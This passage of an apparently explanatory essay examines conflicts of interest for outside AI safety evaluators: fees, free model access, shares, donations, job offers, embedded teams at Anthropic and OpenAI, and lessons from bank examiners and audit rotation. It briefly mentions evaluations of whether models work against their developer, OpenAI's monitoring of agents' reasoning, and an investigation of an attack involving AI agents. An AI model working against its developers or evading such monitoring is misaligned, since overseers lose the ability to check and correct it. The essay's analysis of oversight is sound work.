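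Under the old system, auditors had a reason to report good results even without a fee that depended on them, because they knew that a plant that disliked its report could hire someone else the following year. Changing who paid the auditor would have helped little if the plant had still chosen the auditor. However, the researchers changed how auditors were chosen, where their pay came from and how their work was checked, all at the same time. The experiment therefore supports the whole package, but it cannot show how much each change contributed.

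Applying the Gujarat package to AI would be difficult. Engineers there could check an audit by measuring the same chimney again, but nobody can look up the correct verdict on a safety argument. Back-checking would suit the parts of an evaluation that another team can repeat, such as a test of whether a model helps with a cyberattack. Gujarat's regulator could also make a plant admit an auditor it had not chosen, whereas a developer that admits evaluators voluntarily can refuse any it expects to be harsh, even if a charity pays them.

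### Charging a fee or accepting free access

Unlike METR, Apollo Research generally charges the organisations it works for a fair market price. It refuses work if the payment depends on the outcome, and takes no other grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Apollo presents this as an arrangement for a young industry, to last until other mechanisms look promising.

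There is a good argument for evaluators charging developers. The companies that create the risk then pay for checking it, and evaluation can grow without waiting for donors. If the price is fair, neither side owes the other a favour once the developer has paid and the evaluator has delivered the work, whereas a gift leaves an obligation.

Apollo's rules don't remove the incentive to please a developer in order to win its next contract. They stop a developer from paying more for a good report, but the auditors in Gujarat gave the factories what they wanted without such a bonus. Only a handful of developers build the most advanced models, so losing one as a customer could hurt an evaluator badly. Apollo also requires staff with a financial interest to step aside, but this doesn't address the problem, because everyone's salary may depend on repeat business. A fair market price is also hard to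 determine with so few buyers. None of this shows that Apollo has softened a report.

METR avoids that dependence by relying on donations. According to its policy, as reported by Protos, it has never received payment for an assessment that names a company. However, its free use of developers' models can be worth a lot of money. In the August 2026 investigation, Wijk and colleagues estimated that they used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's credits. OpenAI also let them send requests unusually fast, which they needed to analyse more than a thousand long transcripts.

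Because METR refuses payment, it has no fee to lose when it criticises a developer. The free credits also differ from a lunch that a drug company buys for a doctor, because METR's staff don't personally benefit from them and, in an investigation, the credits are used to examine the company that supplied them. It would be strange to make a charity pay OpenAI $400,000 to find out what OpenAI's agents had done.

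Besides using free access for investigations, METR says it uses "significant free tokens" for its research and engineering. That is closer to a gift, because it saves METR money that it might otherwise have to spend. Barnes has listed free model access among METR's conflicting incentives, and mentioned that several companies provide it continuously, even when METR is not running a particular evaluation. If one of them withdrew free access after a harsh report, METR would have to find the money elsewhere or do less research.

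METR could probably find some of the money to replace the free use it receives. According to its *Updates*, it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. The credits for the OpenAI investigation were worth about 0.6% of that. METR has not published a total for all the free use it receives, so the cost of replacing everything could be much larger. A developer can also refuse to sell access to unreleased models or internal records at any price.

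METR's approach looks better for judging whether a developer is safe because it removes the worry about future fees. Apollo's seems acceptable for more routine tests whose results others can repeat. Neither addresses the developer's power to choose its evaluator. A common fund could address it if developers had to contribute and a separate body assigned the work. That body would need to be independent of the companies paying into the fund and have enough authority to make a developer accept an evaluator it did not want.

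### Shares in AI companies

Shares create a more direct conflict than fees, because a damaging report can make their owner poorer. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reported that Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees and was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market, in November 2026. Within about ten days, its value had fallen towards $1 trillion. A former employee with $1 million in shares at the first day's close would have lost around $400,000 on paper, and would find it hard to ignore the share price when writing about the company.

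The best public discussion of the problem concerns an employee rather than an outside evaluator. Joe Carlsmith had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he wrote about catastrophic risks from AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained why he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. He accepted that a large salary or shares could make him less willing to push for changes that would harm the company commercially. He planned to keep his spending and commitments low enough that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose their value, but acknowledged that some risk of distortion remained. He had a similar conflict before he took the job, because he already owned publicly traded shares whose value was tied to the AI industry.

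A commenter asked why he felt comfortable taking the shares, arguing that someone evaluating Claude's character should not stand to lose huge sums by concluding that further training or deployment was unsafe. An Anthropic employee who owned shares replied that they barely affected his own decisions. He said he did not notice himself thinking about his shares when he argued inside the company for something that would cost it money. He thought his friends, his colleagues and a secure, prestigious job biased him far more, and guessed that living in Berkeley or San Francisco affected a person's outlook at least ten times as much as owning shares.

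Another commenter objected that people are not aware of everything that influences them. Most of Steinman's trainee doctors had not noticed any influence either, which supports the objection. The employee agreed that outsiders had good reason to doubt him. His larger claim is more plausible, because it fits the experiment by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, in which loyalty biased advisers however they were paid. But those advisers stood to gain only a few dollars, while many Anthropic employees own a fortune. Employees can also sell shares much more easily than they can replace their friends. One participant sensibly concluded that if colleagues are the stronger influence, staff should refuse the shares and also have a plan for dealing with their colleagues' influence.

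In an unusually frank reply, Carlsmith said that the conflict was real and that refusing the shares would remove much of it. He was not willing to turn down so much money casually. He wanted to give some of it away, but he also mentioned security, the freedom to fund his own projects, helping his family and perhaps having children. His provisional plan was to accept the shares, keep discussing the question with friends and colleagues, and give them up later if that seemed right. But the decision may get harder with time, as the shares become more valuable and more of the people he consults own them too.

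He also asked what companies should do. A developer could replace shares with cash of equal value, either for all staff or only for safety staff. If it expected safety researchers to refuse shares and gave them nothing in return, they would earn far less than colleagues who make the models more powerful, and some good researchers might choose that work instead. Giving safety staff the equivalent in cash seems the best of these options, though they could still fear for their salaries. One commenter saw an advantage in letting safety researchers keep their shares, because a researcher who urges caution may be more persuasive if she would lose money along with her colleagues.

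That advantage does not apply to outside evaluators. They do not need to persuade a developer's staff that they all have the same stake in the company, and readers will trust them more easily if they own no shares in the companies they assess. They also give up less by refusing shares, because nobody offers them shares as part of their pay. The harder cases are people who earned shares in an earlier job or whose partners own them.

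Selling shares is sometimes impractical, and it may not help much if the owner is a spouse. Holden Karnofsky discussed this in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024), when he was leaving a funder for a research post. His wife, Daniela Amodei, owned Anthropic shares with important voting rights. Giving them all up could have affected how the company was governed, and the decision was hers. Even if she had, he could not have claimed to be impartial while married to the company's president. He concluded that the conflict would remain, but noted that his new role gave him no authority over grants. For a couple in that position, changing jobs does more to limit the conflict than selling shares.

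### Donations from developers' staff

Employees' shares can also reach evaluators as donations. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated that this would come to about $37.8 billion if the company went public at its $380 billion valuation at the time. At $1 trillion, the same stakes would yield roughly $100 billion, though new shares may have diluted them since. Other employees are donating too. One said in the discussion of Carlsmith's move that Anthropic matches charitable donations of shares three to one for relatively early staff, on up to half of their holding, and one to one for later staff, on up to a quarter.

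Much of this money could go to AI safety. Anthropic's safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Transformer reported that Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, had noted that Anthropic's staff could become major donors to the nonprofits most likely to do such reviews. A nonprofit that relied on these donations but owned no Anthropic shares could meet the policy's wording and still lose much of its budget if the share price fell.

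Donors can influence AI safety groups without demanding anything. A writer on an effective altruism forum argued that Anthropic employees would tend to support groups whose work is compatible with the company's continued success, and give less to groups that want it to stop. Over time the friendlier groups could grow and the others shrink, even if every donor acted sincerely. The writer acknowledged that Anthropic's thousands of employees hold many different opinions, and that governments and other foundations might provide enough money to prevent this. As a test, the writer predicted that if the worry is justified, wealth from Anthropic shares would supply more than 40% of AI safety nonprofits' funding within five years, and groups that recommend binding limits on developers would grow more slowly than the rest.

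METR has tightened its rules on donations from AI developers' employees as this money has come closer to arriving. Barnes once wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. By March 2026, METR had told Transformer that it also refused money from people it worked with directly on major decisions about risk, and that it was usually stricter in practice. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made or directed by an employee of a leading AI company.

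Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies and has received funding from OpenAI. Transformer found no published policies on donations from employees of AI developers at the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, three nonprofits that work on AI risk. Groups that do technical research without judging particular companies need such a policy less than evaluators do.

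METR's rule may not cover donations that developers' employees make to pooled funds. The employees don't decide which groups benefit, so the donations may not count as made at their direction. METR receives money from such funds, including one run by Longview Philanthropy, which Transformer considers likely to attract donations from Anthropic's staff. The fund's managers would still know where much of their money came from. METR could ask them to pay its grants using only money from donors who don't work for a developer.

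### Job offers

While the evaluator is finishing her review, her former flatmate mentions that his team is hiring. Even if he means it kindly and she doesn't want the job, a harsh report would now mean criticising people who could soon be her colleagues. A developer could probably also pay her far more than a nonprofit could. Barnes has said that rapidly rising pay at AI companies constrains METR's recruitment.

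Research on people who check companies and later join them is mixed. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, by Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia (2016), examines analysts at credit rating agencies, who judge whether companies are likely to repay their debts. It reports that analysts who later took jobs at companies they rated had given those companies inflated ratings before leaving, compared with the ratings from other agencies. The same analysts did not inflate their ratings of other companies, so it is unlikely that they were simply generous raters.

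By contrast, Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues (2015) found that, among 336 lawyers who brought accounting cases for the Securities and Exchange Commission, those who later moved to private firms had generally been more aggressive in enforcement, as one would expect if they wanted to show off their skill. Some groups showed signs of leniency, including lawyers who joined firms that defend clients against the commission. The effect of job prospects seems to depend on what the future employer wants. A law firm may want to hire a tough opponent, but a company that needs a good credit rating has little reason to hire an analyst who refuses to give it one.

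A developer's safety team may want to hire the person who found a flaw that everyone else missed, while a senior manager at the same company may veto someone who embarrassed it in public. An evaluator who hopes for a job there might therefore become very good at finding technical faults while avoiding criticism of the company's leaders or strategy. Her reports would look rigorous, and readers could not tell what she had chosen not to examine.

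People who come from developers may still own shares in them, hope to return or want to defend work they did there. These loyalties do not always last. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 over safety concerns, joined a protest outside its headquarters on the day the company went public, according to Nolan. Banning former employees from evaluation would exclude some of the best-informed critics as well as those still loyal to the developer.

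### Rules a researcher can adopt

The simplest rule is to accept no personal gifts from a company one assesses, however small. *All Gifts Large and Small* recommends rethinking policies that set arbitrary limits on value, and a limit of zero also means nobody has to work out what a dinner cost. The evaluator or her employer can pay for her lunch at the developer's office, and if her former flatmate invites her to dinner, they can split the bill.

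Free model use needs a different rule, because refusing it could make an evaluation impossible. Before the work starts, the evaluator and the developer should agree in writing on how much the evaluator can use, for which project and until when, so that the credits do not become a general subsidy. The evaluator's report should state what the credits were worth, as METR's did. For research unrelated to the evaluation, it is better to buy access at the normal price if the budget allows.

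An evaluator who charges fees should fix the amount in advance and have the developer pay most of it before seeing any findings. She may still want future contracts from the developer, so her organisation should work out each year what share of its income comes from each developer and whether it could survive losing the largest source. If it could not, it should find other funding before it next evaluates that company. Asking another team to repeat some of its tests would also help, even when nobody doubts the original results.

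Nobody should evaluate a company while owning its shares. The definition of ownership needs to include shares that a person does not have yet. MIT (2017) counts stock options, warrants and other contingent ownership as equity, and its definition of family covers a spouse or domestic partner and dependent children. Open Philanthropy required its grant investigators to list financial interests as well as relationships. A researcher who cannot sell immediately can work on a different company in the meantime. Broad index funds are a reasonable exception, since almost everyone with a pension owns a little of every large company, but a fund that invests mainly in AI is not.

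An evaluator should tell her manager as soon as she seriously considers working for a developer, even if she has no formal offer, and should stop judging that company until she has decided. If she takes the job, a colleague should recheck the borderline judgements in her recent work on the company. Someone who joins from a developer should take no part in evaluating it for an agreed period, and for longer if the work under review is partly their own. No study shows how long that period should be, but it should last at least until the newcomer has sold any shares in the company and the company has replaced the models they helped to build.

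Carlsmith plans to live within his means, which is also good advice for people outside the companies. An evaluator with a few months' savings can afford to lose a contract, turn down a job or resign if her employer asks her to soften a finding. Not everyone can save that much on a nonprofit salary in San Francisco, so funders who want candid evaluators should pay them enough to do so.

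## Working inside the company being studied

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access close to an employee's, so she can find problems that an outsider would not think to ask about. Even if she owns no shares in the company, pays for her own lunches and doesn't want a job there, she may spend most of her week with the people she is assessing, and she will probably make friends. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised such arrangements in September 2026 and announced the details over the next two months, on noticeably different terms.

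### Two sets of terms

On October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started work inside the company. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have company computers, office space and internal systems roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic staff can talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the company's models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it generally tries to share architectural details, after an internal check, when an assessment needs them.

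The six must keep their work secret from the rest of METR, including colleagues who deal with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also cuts the team off from the people best placed to notice if its members start to think like Anthropic's staff.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, the research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may see model versions saved during training, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the task. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI.

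| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Four agreed claims about whether models work against their developer |
| Conversations | Staff may speak as they would to a colleague | Only with employees OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | No veto for the company | Independent conclusions, in two reports |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR may dispute them in public | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions |
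| Money | METR's own funds | Apollo generally charges a market price |

Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. It can suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI decides whom to approve, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

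The other three have narrower tasks. Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and cannot tell the public its results for models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. METR will examine one very large training run, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the four could read Slack, where employees message each other. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz welcomed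 the assessments but pointed out that none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

OpenAI's terms are still better than those of a trial it ran that summer. One researcher each from METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's internal monitoring from July 21 to August 11. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers used company devices that never left the building. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

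Evaluators who stay briefly to answer a fixed question have less time to grow fond of the staff and less discretion to use in the staff's favour. But this arrangement also lets the company largely choose what they will find. METR's broader access at Anthropic is better for evaluation, provided METR takes these social risks seriously.

### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

METR pays for its own work at Anthropic, but the consulting firm Accenture does not. Anthropic announced an embedded evaluation partnership with Accenture on September 18, nearly a month before METR's team arrived. Faculty, an AI company that Accenture had bought in March, would lead the work. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluation. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks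 Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly but thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a pooled fund.

On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, the letter said, evaluators should not be owned or governed by developers, accept payment that depends on their findings, or do other significant business with the developers. The signatories, who later numbered more than 200, included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

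Accenture seems to fail the last of these conditions. It has had a commercial partnership with Anthropic since 2025 to build Claude models into its clients' work, as ABC Money's *Accenture-Anthropic Deal Puts $1bn Each Behind AI Safety* (2026) reported. The partnership probably matters more than the fee. If Accenture spends $1 billion over five years, that is $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of its roughly $70 billion revenue. It could easily survive losing the evaluation work. But a report that Claude was dangerous might frighten the corporate customers to whom Accenture recommends it, and the people who sell to those customers probably have more say at Accenture than the evaluators do.

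Accenture still has advantages as an evaluator. It is distant from the field's social circle, and it has Faculty's experience of testing models for several leading developers. The partnership is also not exclusive, so a softer report from Accenture might look odd beside a harsher one from METR. Accenture could reduce the conflict by barring anyone who sells Claude-related services from setting evaluators' pay or seeing drafts. It would still struggle to meet Anthropic's own conditions for evaluating its most advanced models, which include financial and operational independence from Anthropic. In October, Anthropic said that its partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage and came with more limited access and publication rights.

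A developer may also want to buy the company that evaluates it. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI, where Goodfire works as an evaluator, had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI could still make an offer later.

### Bargaining over the right to publish

METR's terms followed weeks of negotiation. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as October 5, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By October 8, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position, at least towards some evaluators.

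The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. This fear is reasonable, since someone who has watched a model in training knows things that a competitor would pay for. One proposal was to have employees observe the embedded teams as they worked, and another was to stop anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. But to judge a model's risks, readers often need to know how the company trained it, so a rule that protects trade secrets can easily hide information they need. One contract that Reuters saw bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

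Both companies disputed this account. Anthropic said the account did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports and redacted only confidential information.

With new evaluators, however, Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides establish a working relationship. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports and needs Anthropic's approval to publish its findings. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

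A company with secrets to protect has good reason to be cautious with strangers. This caution also means that SecureBio is writing its review knowing that Anthropic will afterwards decide how much to trust it. If evaluators earn the right to criticise the company by getting on well with it, the most agreeable ones may earn that right soonest. Anthropic could avoid this by stating in advance what SecureBio must do to gain more trust, such as completing two projects without a leak, so that the decision does not depend on the review's findings.

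Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for privileged access, whether or not anyone says so. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI executives signed in late September, had done little to change that because it called for independent evaluation without saying how to conduct it. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed its own terms, including private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions.

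### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Private interviews matter because an employee may be afraid to speak in front of a manager. OpenAI's staff had a particular reason to wonder what was safe to say after October 1, 2026, when the company confirmed that it had dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026).

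Two of the three linked their dismissal to outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face. He wrote in a post, reprinted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that OpenAI had told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR but gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor how its AI agents reason.

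Balesni said that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking, which he denied, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang wrote that other employees would conclude that they could lose their jobs for working closely with such groups.

OpenAI's research leaders rejected this on October 9 in a statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said an investigation had found a breach of trust going beyond what the three described in their open letter. They also said the firings had nothing to do with raising concerns, and that many OpenAI researchers already worked productively with outside organisations. They declined to give details because the company generally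 keeps employment matters private.

The two accounts may differ less than they appear to. An employee can sincerely believe he was doing his job while his employer just as sincerely believes he told an evaluator more than it had authorised, especially if nobody wrote down where the limit was. Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. Employees who remain at OpenAI must still decide what to say to evaluators, and the cautious choice is to say less.

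### Friends as informal sources

Before embedded evaluation existed, much of what outsiders understood about developers came from friends who worked there. An employee might explain over dinner why a result was confusing, or hint that a team was unhappy, without revealing secrets. These conversations helped outsiders ask better questions, but they were not dependable, because nobody could check what was said and they favoured researchers who already knew employees.

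Suppose the evaluator joins an embedded team at the company where her former flatmate works, under rules like Apollo's, and he is not on the list of approved employees. One evening he tells her that his team did run the central test a second time, and that the model failed. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an unapproved employee who approaches them, so she may already have broken the agreement by listening. She cannot publish what he said unless the company confirms it or she finds the evidence herself. If she asks for the records of a second run, his managers may wonder how she knew there was one.

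He could lose his job over that dinner, and she could lose her team's access. On the day she accepts the assignment, she should tell him that she can no longer hear about his work in private. That conversation would be sad but fair, since he may not know her rules. She can still see him and talk about anything else. If he thinks the public is in danger, he should get advice from a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, not from a friend under contract to his employer.

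The rules need to replace the information such friendships provided. An embedded team could routinely ask for every run of every important test, so that nobody has to tip it off about a missing one. It could also interview randomly selected employees in addition to those the company suggests. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not yet on the list, and that there is a process for having the company confirm what they learn informally. That process would help with a technical misunderstanding, but less with an employee's complaint about the managers who run it.

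Anthropic's rules avoid much of this difficulty because staff may tell METR's team most things at work, so the flatmate could talk to the evaluator at her desk. However, he would still be choosing what to show her, and she would still be inclined to believe him. A colleague who is not friends with him should check what he tells her.

### How resident bank examiners work

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom American regulators station at the largest banks. The reasoning is that a large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider can, so someone has to examine them from inside. According to Clubic, Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect.

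The examiners work for public agencies such as the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) or the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. They follow one bank all year, reading its internal reports, meeting its managers regularly and reviewing subjects such as lending or computer security in detail. When they find a weakness, the agency can tell the bank to correct it by a deadline, and can restrict the bank's business if it does not. The law requires the bank to open its records, and the bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away.

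Like bank examiners, METR's team works inside the company and has daily contact with its staff, but, as Gyges pointed out, it lacks their legal power. METR can publish its findings, though, whereas bank examiners' reports and ratings are confidential, so the public rarely learns what they found. Because publication is nearly all the power METR has, redactions are more serious for it than for an examiner, who can act on a finding that the public never sees.

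"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks get whole teams with rotating staff and decades of established practice, and predicted that the six would spend most of their time keeping up with what they could now read. A small team that relies on the company's staff to tell it what is worth reading will be easier to steer, even unintentionally.

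### Deference at the New York Fed

Legal power has not always made examiners tough. After the financial crisis, William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine what had gone wrong with its supervision of banks. Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) described staff who deferred too much to the banks and were afraid to contradict their own superiors. Findings went through so many rounds of discussion to reach consensus that strong ones were weakened. One supervisor told Beim they had seen capture set in within three weeks on the job. According to the news organisation ProPublica, senior officials asked Beim to remove that remark, and he refused.

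The New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, in 2011 as one of a new group of specialist examiners and assigned her to the investment bank Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. The Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after seven months. By her account, her superiors had pressed her to soften that finding, and she was dismissed because she refused. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations, parts of which ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* made public in 2014.

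In a recording made after examiners met with Goldman about a deal that troubled them, one examiner worries that pressing too hard might discourage the bank from telling them about such things in future. METR and Redwood had a similar worry in 2026. They wrote in their report on the Hugging Face attack that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators had affected some of their decisions about it. The examiners had less excuse, because Goldman was legally obliged to answer them.

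The New York Fed categorically rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision and said it dismissed Segarra entirely because of her performance. A judge threw out her lawsuit in 2014 on legal grounds, without deciding whose account was right. The recordings alone would be weak evidence about a whole institution, because journalists chose the extracts and Segarra was in dispute with her former employer. They are more persuasive alongside Beim's report, because the Fed itself commissioned that report and it described much the same habits two years before she arrived.

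In both accounts, the examiners' own superiors did much to weaken oversight. Kwak's theory of cultural capture explains why someone who sits among bankers may come to share their outlook. But Segarra sat among them and still reached a harsh conclusion, which her superiors pressed her to soften. An evaluator therefore gains little by sending independent-minded people into a developer if their managers are anxious to keep the access.

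### What rotation gains and loses

Regulators try to limit familiarity by rotating the people who examine or audit a company. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency generally replaces the lead examiner at a large bank after five years, and American law sets the same limit for the partner who leads a company's audit. Senior examiners who leave the government must also wait a year before taking a job at a bank they recently supervised.

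Studies of auditors suggest that long relationships with clients do some harm. In *Audit Partner Tenure and Audit Quality* (2006), Peter Carey and Roger Simnett studied Australian companies from a time when audit partners did not have to rotate. Partners who had had the same client for more than seven years were less likely to warn that a struggling company might not survive. The evidence from other measures of audit quality was less clear, and one measure of earnings manipulation showed no connection with the length of the relationship.

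*Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy, 2004) found that fraud was more likely in the first three years after a company hired an audit firm, and found no evidence that it became more likely after a long relationship. New auditors may miss fraud because they do not yet know what is normal for that company. Dishonest companies may also change auditors more often, which would produce the same pattern. Carcello and Nagy studied whole firms, and replacing a firm loses more knowledge than replacing one partner whose colleagues stay.

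Knowing that a successor is coming may improve an audit more than the successor's fresh view does. Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang tested this with Chinese data in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014). Auditors made companies correct their accounts more often both in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first year. Partners who knew a successor would soon read their files apparently preferred to deal with the problems themselves.

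Andrew Hertzberg, José María Liberti and Daniel Paravisini (2010) found the same behaviour among bankers in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*. A bank in Argentina had a rule of reassigning loan officers after about three years with the same borrowers. As the date approached, the officers reported more bad news about those borrowers, and their ratings predicted defaults more accurately. An officer who hid a bad loan could expect a successor to find it, and would then look careless or dishonest.

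Supervisors can also take turns, as federal and state agencies in the United States do when they examine many state-chartered banks on a fixed timetable. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca and colleagues, showed that the federal agencies lowered the same banks' ratings almost twice as often as the state ones. The timetable made this visible because both kinds of agency examined the same bank. Two evaluators that took turns at one developer could learn from each other's verdicts in the same way, although neither would know at first which of them was right.

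None of these studies involved AI, and a frontier model changes faster than a bank's loan book. An evaluator's knowledge of last year's training methods may soon be out of date, so her employer should lose less by rotating her. But she also knows which database holds the failed tests and who answers questions candidly, and a newcomer would have to learn this.

### Choices for an embedded team

Investigators who stay too briefly can miss evidence. Reuters reported that Wijk and colleagues first planned two days at OpenAI but spent six there, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the earlier data. If they had left on schedule, they would have written their report without those transcripts. Five years is probably too long in a company where colleagues eat, work late and celebrate together. About a year seems a reasonable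 first guess for a general assignment. A team should revise that figure once it knows how long its members take to become useful and how soon they start to talk like employees.

Rotation works better if people leave one at a time. With six evaluators on twelve-month stays, an organisation can replace one person every two months, which keeps the team's average experience between five and seven months. If all six leave together, the average falls from twelve months to zero, and the new evaluators will depend on the company's staff to explain everything, without being able to tell whether the explanations are complete.

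The staggered plan needs six new people a year for each developer, which is a lot for a small nonprofit in a field with few qualified candidates. Eighteen-month stays would reduce the number to four. Moving people straight from one developer to another would save on recruitment, but it would alarm companies that already worry about leaks. Those being moved could do research at home for some months between stays.

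Each departing evaluator should spend a few weeks working alongside her successor. She should hand over notes on where to find records and a list of the borderline points she decided in the company's favour. The successor should then re-examine some of those decisions, and everyone should know from the start that this will happen. The findings from Argentina and China suggest that expecting this review would make the evaluator more careful well before she leaves.

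METR needs to bring in outside reviewers as well as rotate its own. It lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, and a staff member also spent three weeks testing the company's internal monitoring early in 2026. This experience must be valuable, but METR would still have an interest in standing by its earlier verdicts even if it replaced everyone on the team. It could invite another organisation to write every third or fourth review.

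Two people should attend any important interview and write their notes separately before comparing them. The summer trial at OpenAI is a good model because the two researchers came from different organisations and neither could affect the other's promotion. At least one of them should have no friends at the developer. Pairs may come to share blind spots as they grow used to each other, so it is worth changing partners every few months.

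The team should have a supervisor who works from the evaluator's own office, has no close friends at the developer and isn't responsible for preserving the team's access. She also needs permission to see the evidence. If the agreement is as strict as Anthropic's, it may have to name her, or she won't be able to read the work she supervises. A weekly conversation might be enough, in which she could ask what the team has stopped finding strange and which questions it has decided not to raise.

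Segarra's case shows why supervisors need limits too. A supervisor who wants to weaken a finding should give the reasons in writing, and an evaluator who disagrees should be able to attach a dissent that goes to the board. Few evaluators will use this right, but a supervisor who knows about it will think harder before pressuring one.

Social limits should allow ordinary friendliness, because staff say more to someone they have had coffee with than to someone who eats alone. An embedded evaluator can join colleagues for lunch, but she should skip the company's parties, retreats and celebrations of new models, which are meant to make guests feel part of a team. Spending one day a week at her own employer's office would help her remember whom she works for. If she begins a relationship with an employee, or moves in with one, she should leave the assignment. If she already has friends at the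 company, it is easier for her employer to send her to a different developer.

An evaluator working inside a developer should be able to ask for other work without giving a reason, and return to a job at the same pay, so that leaving does not damage her career. Otherwise, if she feels herself getting too close to the developer's staff, she has to either hide it or admit it as a failing. After leaving, she should wait before joining the developer she assessed. The one-year rule for bank examiners is a sensible starting point.

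The organisation also needs to be able to leave. Before the work begins, it should decide what would make it withdraw, such as the company withholding a particular set of records for a month or punishing an employee for answering the organisation's questions. The contract should let it announce that it has left and publish what it had already found, whichever side ends the arrangement. In their letter, the evaluators ask for protection from retaliation, and a right to publish if the work ends early would provide some.

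## Writing and checking findings about people one knows

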